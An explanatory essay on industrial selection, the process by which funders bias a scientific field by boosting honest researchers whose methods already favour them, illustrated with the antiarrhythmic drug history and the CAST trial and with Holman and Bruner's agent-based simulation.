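# Industrial selection: how funding honest scientists can bias a field

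## What is industrial selection, and how does it differ from fraud and selective reporting?

Industrial selection is a way for a company, or any funder with a stake in the answer, to shift what scientists in a field believe without altering results or pressuring anyone. The funder picks researchers whose methods already tend to give results it likes and pays them to do more of the same work. The philosophers of science Holman and Bruner introduced the term in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) to explain how cardiologists came to endorse a class of heart drugs that killed patients. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the study of social media, search engines and AI, where the companies under study also supply much of the research money.

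Suppose a company sells a new food preservative, and two university laboratories test whether it damages the liver. The first feeds it to rats for twelve weeks and measures enzymes in their blood. The second feeds it to rats for two years and examines their livers under a microscope. A toxicologist could defend either choice. The short test is cheap and easy to repeat, while the long one costs far more but catches slow damage. Suppose the preservative does its harm slowly, so that eight in ten short studies find nothing wrong, compared with four in ten long ones. After each laboratory has finished ten studies, a reader who counts them all sees 12 of 20, or 60%, in the preservative's favour.

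The company then pays the first laboratory for thirty more studies. The laboratory publishes them all, and the reader's count becomes 36 of 50, or 72%. Nobody has changed a method, hidden a result or taken an instruction. The first laboratory now has four times as many papers as the second. Its head wins promotion and takes on more doctoral students, who learn the twelve-week test because their laboratory uses it.

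Holman and Bruner think three features of a scientific community are enough to produce this effect if nothing counteracts them: an initial diversity of views, especially about method; a merit-based structure, in which productive researchers gain influence; and industry's ability to hand out resources selectively. The example fails if any of these is missing. If both laboratories ran the two-year test, the company would have no reason to prefer either one. If it had to pay for the thirty extra studies in equal numbers, fifteen at each laboratory, the count would stay at 60%. And if papers brought neither posts nor students, the bias would last only about as long as the grants. Universities would not want to give up the merit-based structure, because they regard it as a virtue.

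A scientist's method bias is the amount by which her honest way of measuring raises or lowers the success rate she records. It is a property of her procedure, which she may have excellent reasons for using. Method diversity is how widely method bias varies across the field.

### What the funder changes

Several other practices also leave a field, or the public, with conclusions that suit a company. In each, the company interferes with something different, so each needs a different remedy.

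| Practice | What changes | Would reading every study, published or not, correct the picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The data | No, unless someone catches the fabrication |
| Pressure on a funded scientist | The scientist's judgement | No, unless readers can discount for it |
| A biased agent who never updates | The scientist: one member of the community does not learn | Only if the others stop listening to that member |
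| Selective sharing | The sample of results that others see | Largely |
| Biased production | The sample of results that others see | Largely, once the unpublished studies come out |
| Industrial selection | The mix of methods in use | No |

Fraud is the most familiar of these, but Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) argue in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, a simulation study of the tobacco industry's tactics, that it is unnecessary, riskier than the alternatives and often less effective. Their reason is that not everyone who smokes gets cancer, so some honest studies will find no link by chance. According to Zocalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion*, dozens of sound studies have found no link between tobacco products and cancer, while hundreds have found one. A company has little need to fabricate results if it can collect genuine but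 misleading ones or pay for research that produces more.

Most critics of industry funding worry that a scientist who takes a grant will, knowingly or not, shade her judgement towards the sponsor. Industry scientists resent the suggestion. Holman and Bruner cite three of them, Brain, Stavely and Ortego, who replied in 2016 that government, industry and academia all recruit from the same universities, laboratories and mentors, and who called the suspicion "completely irrational". Both sides assume that if money does harm, it does so by changing the scientist. In industrial selection, the scientist already holds the view that attracts the money. The usual safeguards, such as freedom to publish, protection for whistle-blowers and third-party oversight, do not prevent it, because the field can become biased even if every scientist complies with them.

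A dispute over sugar shows how easily people confuse industrial selection with fraud and selective reporting. In 2016, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, reported that a sugar-industry foundation had paid Harvard doctors in the 1960s for a literature review that played down sugar's role in heart disease and emphasized fat's. Two years later, the historian Gerald Oppenheimer and a colleague objected that the doctors had already held this view and published influential work supporting it. They added that John Yudkin, the leading advocate of the case against sugar, had taken money from the dairy and egg industries. Zocalo Public Square's essay accepts the objection but considers it irrelevant, since industrial selection means choosing people who already agree. That seems right, but one commissioned review establishes only that the foundation chose a sympathetic team.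 It doesn't show whether the foundation's money changed what nutrition scientists as a group did, and the doctors' earlier influence suggests that the field was already leaning toward their view.

Design bias, a term from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, is closer still to industrial selection. It occurs when researchers who want a particular finding choose the study design most likely to yield it. Their example involves p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed. Meta's researchers accepted a lenient threshold of 0.1 when they measured benefits to users' well-being. The collaborations that looked for harmful effects on the 2020 US election corrected more strictly for having tested many outcomes. One of them estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and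 0.076 after it, so the result was reported as not significant, though it would have passed the threshold used for well-being. A statistician could defend either standard. Design bias therefore differs from industrial selection in how the method came to be chosen, which a reader cannot see in the finished paper. Under industrial selection, the scientist settled on her method before the funder arrived and would have kept it without the grant.

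Holman and Bruner's earlier paper, *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), models a cruder kind of influence. It adds to a community of honest truth-seekers one agent who produces skewed evidence and never changes position, whatever the others find. This agent stands for an industry representative who talks regularly to doctors about a drug. With the agent present, the community never settles on the truth, but its members can defend themselves by sharing more results with one another, or by learning whom to trust and in time ignoring the biased source. Under industrial selection there is no such source to ignore, because every scientist is honest and learns. Distrusting outliers could even backfire, because once the funded method has spread, the outliers are the researchers who still use the other one.

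Selective sharing and biased production influence the audience for science without interfering with the science itself. Weatherall and colleagues define selective sharing as finding and promoting independent research that supports the industry's position. In 1954 the tobacco companies' research committee sent a pamphlet of such research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. In simulations, a propagandist searches the scientists' results each round and passes on to policy makers only those that favour the worse option. Under many settings, the scientists reach the truth while the policy makers become almost certain that the worse option is better.

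In biased production, a propagandist runs its own studies with sound methods but publishes only the convenient ones. Small studies make this easier. Suppose a new treatment works 55% of the time, the existing one works 50% of the time, and a company wants the new one to look worse. It can afford to treat 1,000 patients. One large trial would almost certainly favour the new treatment. But the company could instead run 1,000 trials of one patient each and publish the 450 or so failures. One-patient trials are absurd as science, but the example shows the direction of the effect. In the simulations, the propagandist always did best by splitting its data into the smallest studies.

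A reader who had every study would see through either tactic. Having every study would not help against industrial selection, because the full set is itself biased, as in the preservative example, where the reader had all fifty studies. Industrial selection also misleads the scientists themselves, whereas selective sharing leaves them with accurate beliefs that the public does not hear about.

The practices can reinforce one another. Weatherall and colleagues point out that industrial selection fills a literature with favourable results, which gives a propagandist more to share. They also suggest that a company with money to spend on science would do better to spend it on industrial selection than on biased production, though this is a judgement they did not test by simulation. They extend the term to funding convenient research topics as well as convenient methods. Bak-Coleman and colleagues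 use a separate term, industrial distraction, for funding accurate work on other causes of a harm.

### How a simulation represents scientists at work

Industrial selection is hard to isolate from history alone, because in any real case a sceptic can say that the funding must have influenced the scientists, even if they never noticed. Holman and Bruner therefore used an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many individuals follow simple rules and the modeller observes how the group behaves. Their simulated scientists form beliefs by a rule that ignores who pays them, so any bias in the group must have another source. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) defends the technique more generally, arguing that a modeller can leave out confirmation bias to see what society would look like without it, while an experimenter cannot ask people to stop being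 prone to it.

These models treat the scientific question as a two-armed bandit problem, a choice between two slot machines whose payout rates the gambler doesn't know and can learn only by playing. For a doctor, the machines are two treatments and a payout is a patient who recovers. Weatherall and colleagues use a simple version in which everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more or slightly less often, say 55% or 45% of the time, and nobody knows which. Each simulated doctor, or agent, has a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how probable she thinks it is that B is the better treatment. She gives her next batch of patients B if her credence is above 0.5 and A if it is below.

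In this set-up, doctors who use A learn nothing new about B. If a run of unlucky results pushes everyone's credence below 0.5, nobody tries B again, so no new evidence about it comes in and the community stays wrong permanently.

After each batch the agents revise their credences by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is easiest to follow in terms of odds:

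new odds that B is better = old odds × (probability of the result if B is better ÷ probability of the result if B is worse)

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) works through a case with four medical researchers whose credences that a new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two think it worth trying. The treatment is better, but both get slightly discouraging results, each with a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. (Four recoveries among ten patients would be evidence of about this strength if the treatment works either 55% or 45% of the time.) Each result multiplies every researcher's odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds. The most optimistic researcher starts at odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.94, and the two results reduce them to 0.86, a credence of 0.46. The others fall to 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32.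 With all four now below 0.5, they abandon the better treatment. Nobody has reasoned badly, and when the treatment is better, the chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

If the optimist had heard only about her own experiment, her credence would have dropped to 0.56 and she would have run another. So it matters who hears from whom, which modellers represent with a communication network, a diagram in which each scientist is a point and a line joins any two who see each other's results. In a cycle, the scientists form a ring and each hears from two neighbours, while in a complete network everyone hears from everyone.

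Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each network at each size and found that cycles reached the truth more often than complete networks, but took much longer. When scientists share results with only a few others, a misleading result stays in one part of the network, and someone elsewhere keeps testing the better option long enough to show that it is better. Philosophers call this the Zollman effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), later work found it only in hard problems, with few scientists, small batches of evidence and little difference between the options.

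How much such simulations reveal about real science is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some critics want modellers to validate abstract models against data before drawing lessons from them. Weatherall and colleagues claim only that their model is realistic enough to explore processes that could really occur, and they rely on historians for evidence that the tobacco companies did act this way.

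The researchers in Zollman's model hold different beliefs about which treatment is better, but all those who try the new one play the same machine, and enough pulls will reveal its true success rate. Holman and Bruner kept the bandit, the network and Bayes' rule, but gave each scientist a separate machine. In their model, two doctors can prescribe the same drug to similar patients and honestly record different success rates because they count different things as success. More data no longer guarantees a better answer, since the answer depends on whose method produced the data, and a funder can decide whose method produces most of it.

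## What happened with the antiarrhythmic heart drugs?

An arrhythmia is an irregular heartbeat. The drugs in this case treated a common kind, the ventricular extra beat, in which one of the heart's main pumping chambers contracts before it has filled. Extra beats are usually harmless and often go unnoticed. But people who have frequent extra beats after a heart attack face a higher risk of sudden death. Occasionally, an extra beat sets off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the heart from pumping blood.

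In 1978 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown, whose early work had led to the defibrillator, told a national meeting of cardiologists that suppressing extra beats could prevent these deaths. In *The Fundamental Antagonism*, a doctoral dissertation on science and commerce in medicine, Holman (2015) stresses how cautious the proposal was. Lown warned that the available drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse, and said most patients with extra beats needed only reassurance. He sorted arrhythmias into five grades and thought the benefits of treatment outweighed the risks only in the two most severe. By that standard, nearly 85% of the patients manufacturers hoped to treat should not have taken the drugs.

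### Three ways to judge a drug

Researchers have to follow many patients for years to learn whether a drug prevents deaths. They can learn whether it suppresses extra beats in days or weeks by fitting each patient with a Holter monitor, a portable recorder of the heart's electrical activity. Suppression was a surrogate endpoint, a quick and cheap measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. Surrogates are common in medicine. AIDS researchers, for example, counted T cells, a type of immune cell, instead of waiting to see who died. A surrogate is misleading when a drug improves the measurement without improving the outcome.

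Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about which test of antiarrhythmic drugs to trust. Lown's group at Harvard used death as its main endpoint and treated only high-risk patients. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were making their reputations by measuring how well drugs suppressed extra beats. Some researchers took a middle position, using timed electrical pulses to stimulate the heart and see whether a drug prevented a dangerous rhythm. According to Holman and Bruner, this test was also quick, but it was more invasive and tended to make the drugs look less effective.

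*Inefficacy and proarrhythmic effects of flecainide and encainide* reported unfavourable results for the two drugs at the centre of the later disaster. Doctors could still induce a dangerous rhythm in 9 of 11 patients taking encainide and 23 of 28 taking flecainide, so the drugs passed this test in only 7 of 39 patients (18%). These patients already had sustained arrhythmias, which are more serious than occasional extra beats, so the severity of their illness may partly explain the poor results.

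The electrical test had practical drawbacks too. At a mid-1980s workshop on the test, covered by the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, one cardiologist put the hospital cost of a first test at $1,000 to $2,200. He counted five deaths and 19 perforated hearts among about 8,500 procedures. Robert Temple of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, still thought it inadequate to launch an antiarrhythmic drug without any experience of the test. Morganroth would not have required the test for drugs aimed at milder arrhythmias. Philip Podrid, a Harvard colleague of Lown's, preferred it for lethal arrhythmias but accepted Holter monitoring as a standard way to test drugs in other patients. By then, at least, the two sides were closer than a simple contrast between Lown and Morganroth suggests.

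### Whom the companies supported

Drug companies looking for academic partners approached researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference in Philadelphia in October 1980 on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs. Morganroth, Moore and colleagues (1981) published the proceedings as *The Evaluation of New Antiarrhythmic Drugs*. Three of the talks dealt with measuring efficacy. One speaker said that measuring the prevention of cardiac death was "unreasonably expensive" and explained how to use the suppression of extra beats as a substitute. Another argued that Lown's grades were unsuitable for research, and Morganroth described how to analyse the data on extra beats. Researchers with other views attended, but the organisers did not give them speaking slots.

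Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, draws on a later version of Holman's history in which the FDA helped to organise the conference. In that version, Morganroth used his position as chairman to prevent critical discussion of the suppression hypothesis, although critics asked for it several times. Choosing a chairman who already agrees with you is industrial selection, but keeping critics from being heard interferes more directly and would have helped the companies whatever methods researchers were using.

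Winkle, a researcher whom the drug companies had favoured, lost their support after he reported inconvenient findings. While he was testing encainide, which Bristol-Myers sold as Enkaid, one of his patients developed a rapid heartbeat that standard treatment could not stop. He went back through 140 other cases and found ten other serious incidents, some of them fatal. Three journals rejected his paper before the *American Heart Journal*, whose editor he knew, accepted it. Holman and Bruner report that companies cancelled their contracts with him. In his dissertation, Holman writes instead that 3M, the maker of flecainide, broke off talks about future trials and that no company hired him for research again. In both accounts, the companies put their money elsewhere, and nobody attacked Winkle publicly or told him what to write. Other researchers could see what had happened to him, and it may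 have made some of them warier of reporting similar findings. If so, the companies' decision worked as pressure as well as selection.

Morganroth continued to receive grants from 3M and at least a dozen other manufacturers, and he published prolifically. Researchers with similar views wrote textbooks, organised symposia and sat on the FDA's advisory panels. By 1986, researchers without industry money were also using suppression to test drugs, and Holman and Bruner say it had become the field's default method. Flecainide reached the US market that year as Tambocor, and encainide followed in 1987.

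### The trial that counted deaths

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether suppressing extra beats saved lives. The investigators recruited people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine while doctors checked the effect with a Holter monitor. Only patients whose extra beats diminished entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo. This design favoured the hypothesis, because treatment had already reduced extra beats, the surrogate, in everyone being compared.

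By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the first phase and 1,727 of them (75%) had gone on to the second. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) compared 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide with 725 taking a placebo, over an average of ten months. The other 272 second-phase patients were in the moricizine part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final number of deaths.

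| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia or non-fatal cardiac arrest, preliminary count | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause, preliminary count | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Death from any cause, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. On the preliminary figures, that is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The result surprised the trial's safety board, according to *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an editorial published soon afterwards. The investigators stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide but continued to test moricizine. They ended that study early too, after 17 patients on moricizine died in its opening phase, compared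 with three on a placebo.

CAST is an example of method bias. Treatment suppressed arrhythmias in 75% of the patients who entered the trial, but two of the three drugs more than doubled the risk of death. A researcher who measured only suppression could have reported every result accurately and repeated the study many times without discovering the increased risk.

The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is much less certain. Holman cites estimates of 240,000 to 700,000 deaths in the United States during the 1980s. Holman and Bruner write more loosely of tens, if not hundreds, of thousands. Any such total depends on assumptions about patients whom CAST did not study. The CAST investigators wrote that they did not know whether their results applied to other kinds of patient, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, contends that doctors have since applied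 those results too widely.

In *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) responded to Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine*, which had compared the drugs' death toll to that of a war. They reasoned that if the new drugs had killed thousands of people a year, the national coronary death rate should have risen above its trend as sales grew and dropped back after CAST. Instead, the rate fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales were near their peak, and 103 in 1990. They concluded that the drugs could not have caused an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

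This is good evidence against a sudden wave of deaths from the two new drugs, but weaker evidence about antiarrhythmics as a class. Total sales of antiarrhythmics had been falling slightly before CAST, so the new drugs were mostly replacing older ones. If the older drugs were also killing people, the death toll could have been large and steady without producing a bump. The lead author also seems to have already thought highly of flecainide. *A proposal for the clinical use of flecainide* (Anderson, Stewart and Crevey, 1984) had credited it with "unsurpassed efficacy".

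### How much of this was selection?

The best evidence for industrial selection is that Morganroth advocated the same method before and after he began working with industry. Holman and Bruner found this by comparing papers he published in 1978 and 1986. It makes it unlikely that the money changed his mind. But he is only one researcher, and Holman concedes that for many members of the advisory panels, it is difficult to tell whether they took industry money because of their views or came to their views because of the money.

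Cardiologists also had reasons of their own to believe in suppression. In about 80% of the deaths recorded on Holter monitors, a rapid, abnormal rhythm had led to fibrillation. Extra beats predicted death even after researchers allowed for damage to the heart. In many patients, the drugs could block dangerous rhythms that doctors tried to induce electrically. However, Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* notes that a 1983 systematic review found no sign that the drugs reduced deaths. Still, a well-informed cardiologist who had never met a drug company representative could reasonably have believed the hypothesis.

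Cost is another rival explanation. Testing for suppression took weeks rather than years, so researchers with small budgets had good reason to choose it. Holman and Bruner treat its use by researchers without industry money as evidence that the method had spread from industry-funded researchers. But researchers without industry money would also have used it if it were simply the test they could afford.

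The FDA's decision must have mattered as well. Once the FDA accepted suppression as evidence of efficacy, every company seeking approval had a reason to measure it. The decision was not independent of industry, since the FDA relied on an expert consensus formed at the Philadelphia conference. But a regulator can change a field's methods much faster than professors can by training students. Only six years separated the conference from the 1986 study that Holman and Bruner cite as an example of work without industry funding. New students can have accounted for only a small part of the shift in that time, and established researchers probably changed their methods or followed the FDA's lead.

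Marketing also affected what doctors prescribed, whatever researchers believed. Holman describes how 3M published the same dosing trial six times, with different academics as lead authors. According to Pink Sheet, Bristol-Myers promoted Enkaid for mild arrhythmias even though the FDA had tried to get the company to revise its promotional materials. Even after CAST, prescribing did not simply follow the science. Sales of Mexitil, a related drug that CAST had not tested, rose by 45% in the following year. Anderson and colleagues report that sales of the newer drugs, which had at most a fifth of the market, fell by 75%. That should have cut sales of the whole class by about 15%, but they fell by 12%, so doctors were apparently moving some patients to other drugs of the same class. The number of deaths is therefore a poor measure of the strength of industrial selection, since advertising may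 account for many of the prescriptions.

Industry-funded researchers took leading roles in CAST, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the companies had corrupted cardiology. Their participation fits Holman and Bruner's claim that these scientists were honest, and it shows that some researchers were still willing to test the consensus. Until CAST, the obstacle had been funding. Holman points out that no company had an incentive to run a long trial of survival, because a bad result would hurt sales and a good one would only confirm what doctors already believed.

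The case shows that companies can favour researchers for views they already hold, and that those researchers can become influential while their method becomes standard. It cannot show how far the method would have spread without the money, because there is no comparison case in which companies funded Lown and Morganroth equally. The retellings do not independently confirm the history, since Holman's account relies heavily on Moore's book and Leefmann assumes for the sake of argument that Holman's history is correct. A historian could reduce the uncertainty by counting the studies that used each method, by year and funder. A modeller can make the missing comparison directly by running a simulation with and without the company's money, but only for an invented community.

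## How does the original simulation work, and what did it find?

Holman and Bruner made this comparison with a simulated community of 20 scientists choosing between two options. Option A, giving patients no drug, succeeds 50% of the time. Option B, giving them the drug, succeeds 45% of the time, so patients do better without it. A company that sells the drug wants the scientists to prefer B. The gap of five percentage points is close to the difference in survival that CAST found, but this is probably a coincidence, since the simulation uses round numbers and none of its parameters were estimated from cardiology.

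Holman and Bruner started from a later version of Zollman's network model and made three changes. Zollman's scientists all run the same number of trials, face the same success rate when they test the same option, and never leave. In the new model, scientists run different numbers of trials, each has her own success rate for each option, and newcomers occasionally replace existing scientists. The company can affect only the number of trials, by paying for a scientist to run more.

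### What happens in each round

Before the first round, the computer gives every scientist two personal success rates, one for the drug and one for no drug. It draws each from a normal distribution (bell curve) centred on the true rate, with standard deviation σ. For each treatment, about two thirds of scientists get a rate within σ of the true one. If σ is 0.05, for example, about two thirds have a rate between 40% and 50% for the drug.

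For example, one cardiologist might count a treatment as successful if the patient's heartbeat is regular after a week, and record success rates of 52% with the drug and 48% without it. A colleague who counts patients still alive after two years might record 44% and 51%. The first cardiologist's method bias is +7 percentage points for the drug and −2 for no drug, and it stays the same throughout her career.

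The computer also gives each scientist an output, drawn uniformly from 50 to 100 trials per round, and a random initial opinion of each option. After that, every round follows the same steps:

1. Each scientist spends all her trials on the option she currently thinks better.
2. She updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.
3. With probability 0.02, one scientist, chosen at random, leaves the community.
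4. If someone has left, a newcomer arrives and copies the method of one of the remaining scientists.

Holman and Bruner refer readers to Zollman for the updating step. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) describes Zollman's later version, which represents a scientist's belief as a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible she finds each possible success rate. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape, and each starts at a random value between 0 and 4. Every success she hears about adds 1 to α, and every failure adds 1 to β. Her best estimate of the success rate is α ÷ (α + β).

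Suppose a scientist starts with α = 3 and β = 1 for the drug, so she expects it to work 75% of the time. She tries it on 75 patients and 34 recover. Her estimate becomes (3 + 34) ÷ (4 + 75), or 47%. If her estimate for no drug is 50%, she will switch to no drug in the next round. Her starting values carried only as much weight as four patients, so one batch of 75 was enough to change her mind. With starting values this small, the scientists' first opinions soon stop mattering much, and their beliefs depend on whose results they hear.

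The newcomer's choice of whom to copy gives the model its merit-based structure. If scientist k runs E_k trials per round, then

chance of copying k = E_k ÷ total trials per round of everyone the newcomer could copy

A scientist who runs 100 trials per round is therefore twice as likely to train the newcomer as one who runs 50. Biologists call this kind of replacement a Moran process, a model of evolution in which the population size stays fixed and members are replaced one at a time by copies of others. Holman and Bruner chose it partly because, in large populations, it behaves much like the replicator dynamics, a standard model of biological and cultural evolution.

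*The Cultural Evolution of Science* (Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino, 2022), a review of such models, distinguishes two ways professional rewards can change how scientists work. Scientists may deliberately adjust their methods to win the rewards. Or they may keep the same methods, and those who happen to succeed pass theirs on, for instance by placing many students in prominent jobs. The simulation includes only the second process.

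The newcomer copies both of her teacher's personal success rates exactly, but the computer draws her output and beliefs afresh. She therefore starts with her teacher's way of measuring success and a random opinion of the drug, as if she had trained in a laboratory without reading any of its papers. She then learns from the new results that she and her colleagues produce. Evidence gathered with older methods influences the field only while scientists who remember it are still working.

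Turnover is slow compared with learning. One scientist leaves about every 50 rounds, and in that time 20 average scientists run 75,000 trials in total. Twenty departures take about 1,000 rounds. A footnote in the paper could also mean that each scientist has a 2% chance of leaving each round, which would make turnover 20 times as fast. On either reading, each scientist typically produces thousands of results before she leaves.

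### How often an honest method favours the drug

A scientist's method favours the drug if her personal rate for the drug is higher than her personal rate for no drug. The first rate minus the second averages −0.05. Since the computer draws the rates independently, their variances add, and the difference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ√2. The proportion of methods that wrongly favour the drug is the area under the curve above zero.

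If σ is 0.05, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.071, so zero lies 0.71 standard deviations above the average and about 24% of methods are on the wrong side of zero. If σ is 0.10, zero is 0.35 standard deviations above the average and the proportion rises to 36%. As σ increases, the proportion approaches a half, because the differences between methods become much larger than the difference between the treatments.

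These errors would do little harm if all 20 methods carried equal weight. The average would then favour the drug in fewer than one community in 1,000 at σ = 0.05, and in about 6% of communities at σ = 0.10. At these levels of diversity, a community is therefore unlikely to reach the wrong conclusion because of its starting mix of methods alone. It is much more likely to do so if some methods come to carry more weight than others, which can happen by chance through turnover or because a company chooses whom to fund.

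### Whom the company funds

The company funds any scientist whose personal rate for the drug exceeds 0.45 + T, where T is the funding threshold. In the main simulations T is 0.03, so a scientist qualifies if her method gives the drug a success rate above 48%. The company knows each scientist's rate exactly. Everyone who qualifies can run F extra trials in every round, and Holman and Bruner compared F values of 0, 20 and 100.

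The rules determine how many scientists qualify on average before any turnover. The percentages in this table follow from the normal distributions and do not appear in the paper.

| σ | Methods that favour the drug | Methods the company funds (T = 0.03) | Funded methods that favour no drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4% | 7% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 24% | 27% | 43% |
| 0.10 | 36% | 38% | 34% |

At σ = 0.05, the company would fund between five and six of the 20 scientists. It would pay for about 7% of all the trials in the field with F = 20, and about 27% with F = 100. Neither share seems extreme for a field like drug research, where industry is a major source of money. The company's budget has no limit, so its spending grows as more scientists qualify.

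Holman and Bruner describe two effects of the extra trials. A funded scientist immediately has more influence on her colleagues, because they hear more results from her. She is also more likely to train the next newcomer.

The immediate effect alone is usually too small to make the drug look better. Suppose σ is 0.05 and all 20 scientists are testing the drug. Without funding, their pooled success rate would average 45%. With F = 20 this rises to 45.4%, and with F = 100 to 46.6%, still well below the 50% for no drug. But the funded scientists alone average about 51%. If their methods replaced all the others, the community would record a slightly higher success rate with the drug than without it. In a typical community, then, the company depends mostly on the slower effect, in which funded scientists train a growing share of the field.

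### How funding changes who trains the newcomers

Suppose 5 of the 20 scientists qualify for funding. Without it, each scientist would run 75 trials per round, so those five would produce a quarter of the community's output and, on average, train a quarter of the newcomers. Funding changes their share as follows.

| Funding boost (F) | Trials per round by each funded scientist | Trials by all five | Trials by all 20 | Five's share of new trainees |
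|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 375 | 1,500 | 25% |
| 20 | 95 | 475 | 1,600 | 30% |
| 100 | 175 | 875 | 2,000 | 44% |

(Someone has always just left when a newcomer arrives, so the exact share depends on who it was. Averaged over all 20 possible departures, it is almost the same as in the table.)

Without funding, this group would train about five of the first 20 newcomers. If the shares in the table stayed fixed, it would train about six with F = 20 and nearly nine with F = 100. Even one extra trainee can raise the group's share further, because the company judges newcomers by the same rule as everyone else. A newcomer who has copied a qualifying method also qualifies, so she gets the same boost and the same advantage in training the next newcomer. Once nine of the 20 scientists use funded methods, their share of new trainees at F = 100 rises to about 66%.

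The simulated company keeps funding a method regardless of who uses it. Real grants are less automatic, since a company may lose interest in a laboratory when its head retires.

### What the simulations found

For each funding boost F, Holman and Bruner plotted the proportion of scientists who ended up choosing the better option, no drug, against the method diversity σ². Without industry money, the proportion falls as method diversity rises, and at moderate levels of diversity many simulations end with all 20 scientists using the drug. The curve for F = 20 lies below the one for no funding, and the curve for F = 100 is lower still. Even small funding boosts and low thresholds made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option.

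Some communities in this model would settle on the drug even without the company's money, so a community that settles on it doesn't prove that the company succeeded. Only the gap between the curves measures the effect of funding. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of scientists reach the right answer without the company's funding and 60% reach it with the company's funding. The company would be responsible for 20 of the 40 percentage points of error.

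The funded communities also run more trials in total, so the comparison changes both the amount of research and who does it. The extra research probably does not explain the harm, which comes from boosting only some scientists. If the company gave everyone the same boost, productive scientists would have less of an advantage over the rest, and the community would have more data from every method.

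If σ is zero, industrial selection doesn't occur, because every scientist records the true rates, nobody's rate for the drug reaches 48%, and the company has no one to fund. If it lowered its standards and funded someone anyway, it would only add to the evidence against its own drug. A little diversity makes almost no difference. The share of communities that begin with at least one scientist who qualifies would be about 3% at σ = 0.01, but about three quarters at σ = 0.02.

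Bad luck in the data is unlikely to explain most of the errors, because the scientific problem in this simulation is fairly easy. Rosenstock and colleagues ran a version of Zollman's model in which six scientists, whose methods did not differ, each ran 1,000 trials per round. When the gap between the options was at least about three percentage points, both sparsely and densely connected communities found the better one almost every time. Holman and Bruner's scientists run fewer trials per round, about 1,500 in total compared with 6,000, but the gap is wider and they could nearly always detect it if their methods did not differ. This may also be why Holman and Bruner found the same general pattern in sparse and dense networks, since the Zollman effect protects a community against unlucky results but not against a method that gives the wrong answer every time.

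Holman and Bruner do not say how many times they ran each setting or how many rounds each run lasted, so a reader cannot judge the size of the effect. The number of rounds matters because methods in the model spread through training, and a short run would capture mainly the immediate influence of the extra trials. The direction of the effect is clear from the paper, but the heights of the curves are not reliable estimates for a real field.

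Philosophers disagree about how far a model this simple should influence policy. In an online exchange with Šešelja in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Rubin values the model as a counterexample to the belief that industry money corrupts science only by corrupting researchers. That belief underlies disclosure rules and ethics training. Rubin adds that a counterexample deserves attention only if its assumptions are plausible and its result does not depend on a narrow choice of settings.

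Šešelja replies with a well-known model of housing segregation. It shows that a mild preference for similar neighbours could divide a city, and the result holds under many settings. Real segregation may still have another main cause that the model leaves out, such as institutional racism. The same could be true of industry funding, because a company that can select scientists can also put pressure on them, as Winkle's case suggests. The simulation excludes pressure, so it is good evidence that selection alone can bias a field, but it doesn't show how much of a real bias comes from selection and how much from pressure.

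### What the company and the scientists overlook

The company chooses scientists only by their rate for the drug. For example, a scientist whose method gives 50% for the drug and 55% for no drug qualifies for funding, although her method correctly favours no drug. At σ = 0.05, more than four in ten of the funded methods favour no drug, as the earlier table shows. A shrewder company would fund scientists according to the difference between their two rates.

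The company also doesn't require funded scientists to test its product. They use their extra trials, like their others, on whichever option they think is better. Once a community believes that going without the drug is better, a funded scientist uses the company's money to test that option further. She still trains more newcomers, which can help the company later if her method happens to favour the drug. Few real companies would pay for such trials, so this feature probably makes the simulated company less effective than a real one.

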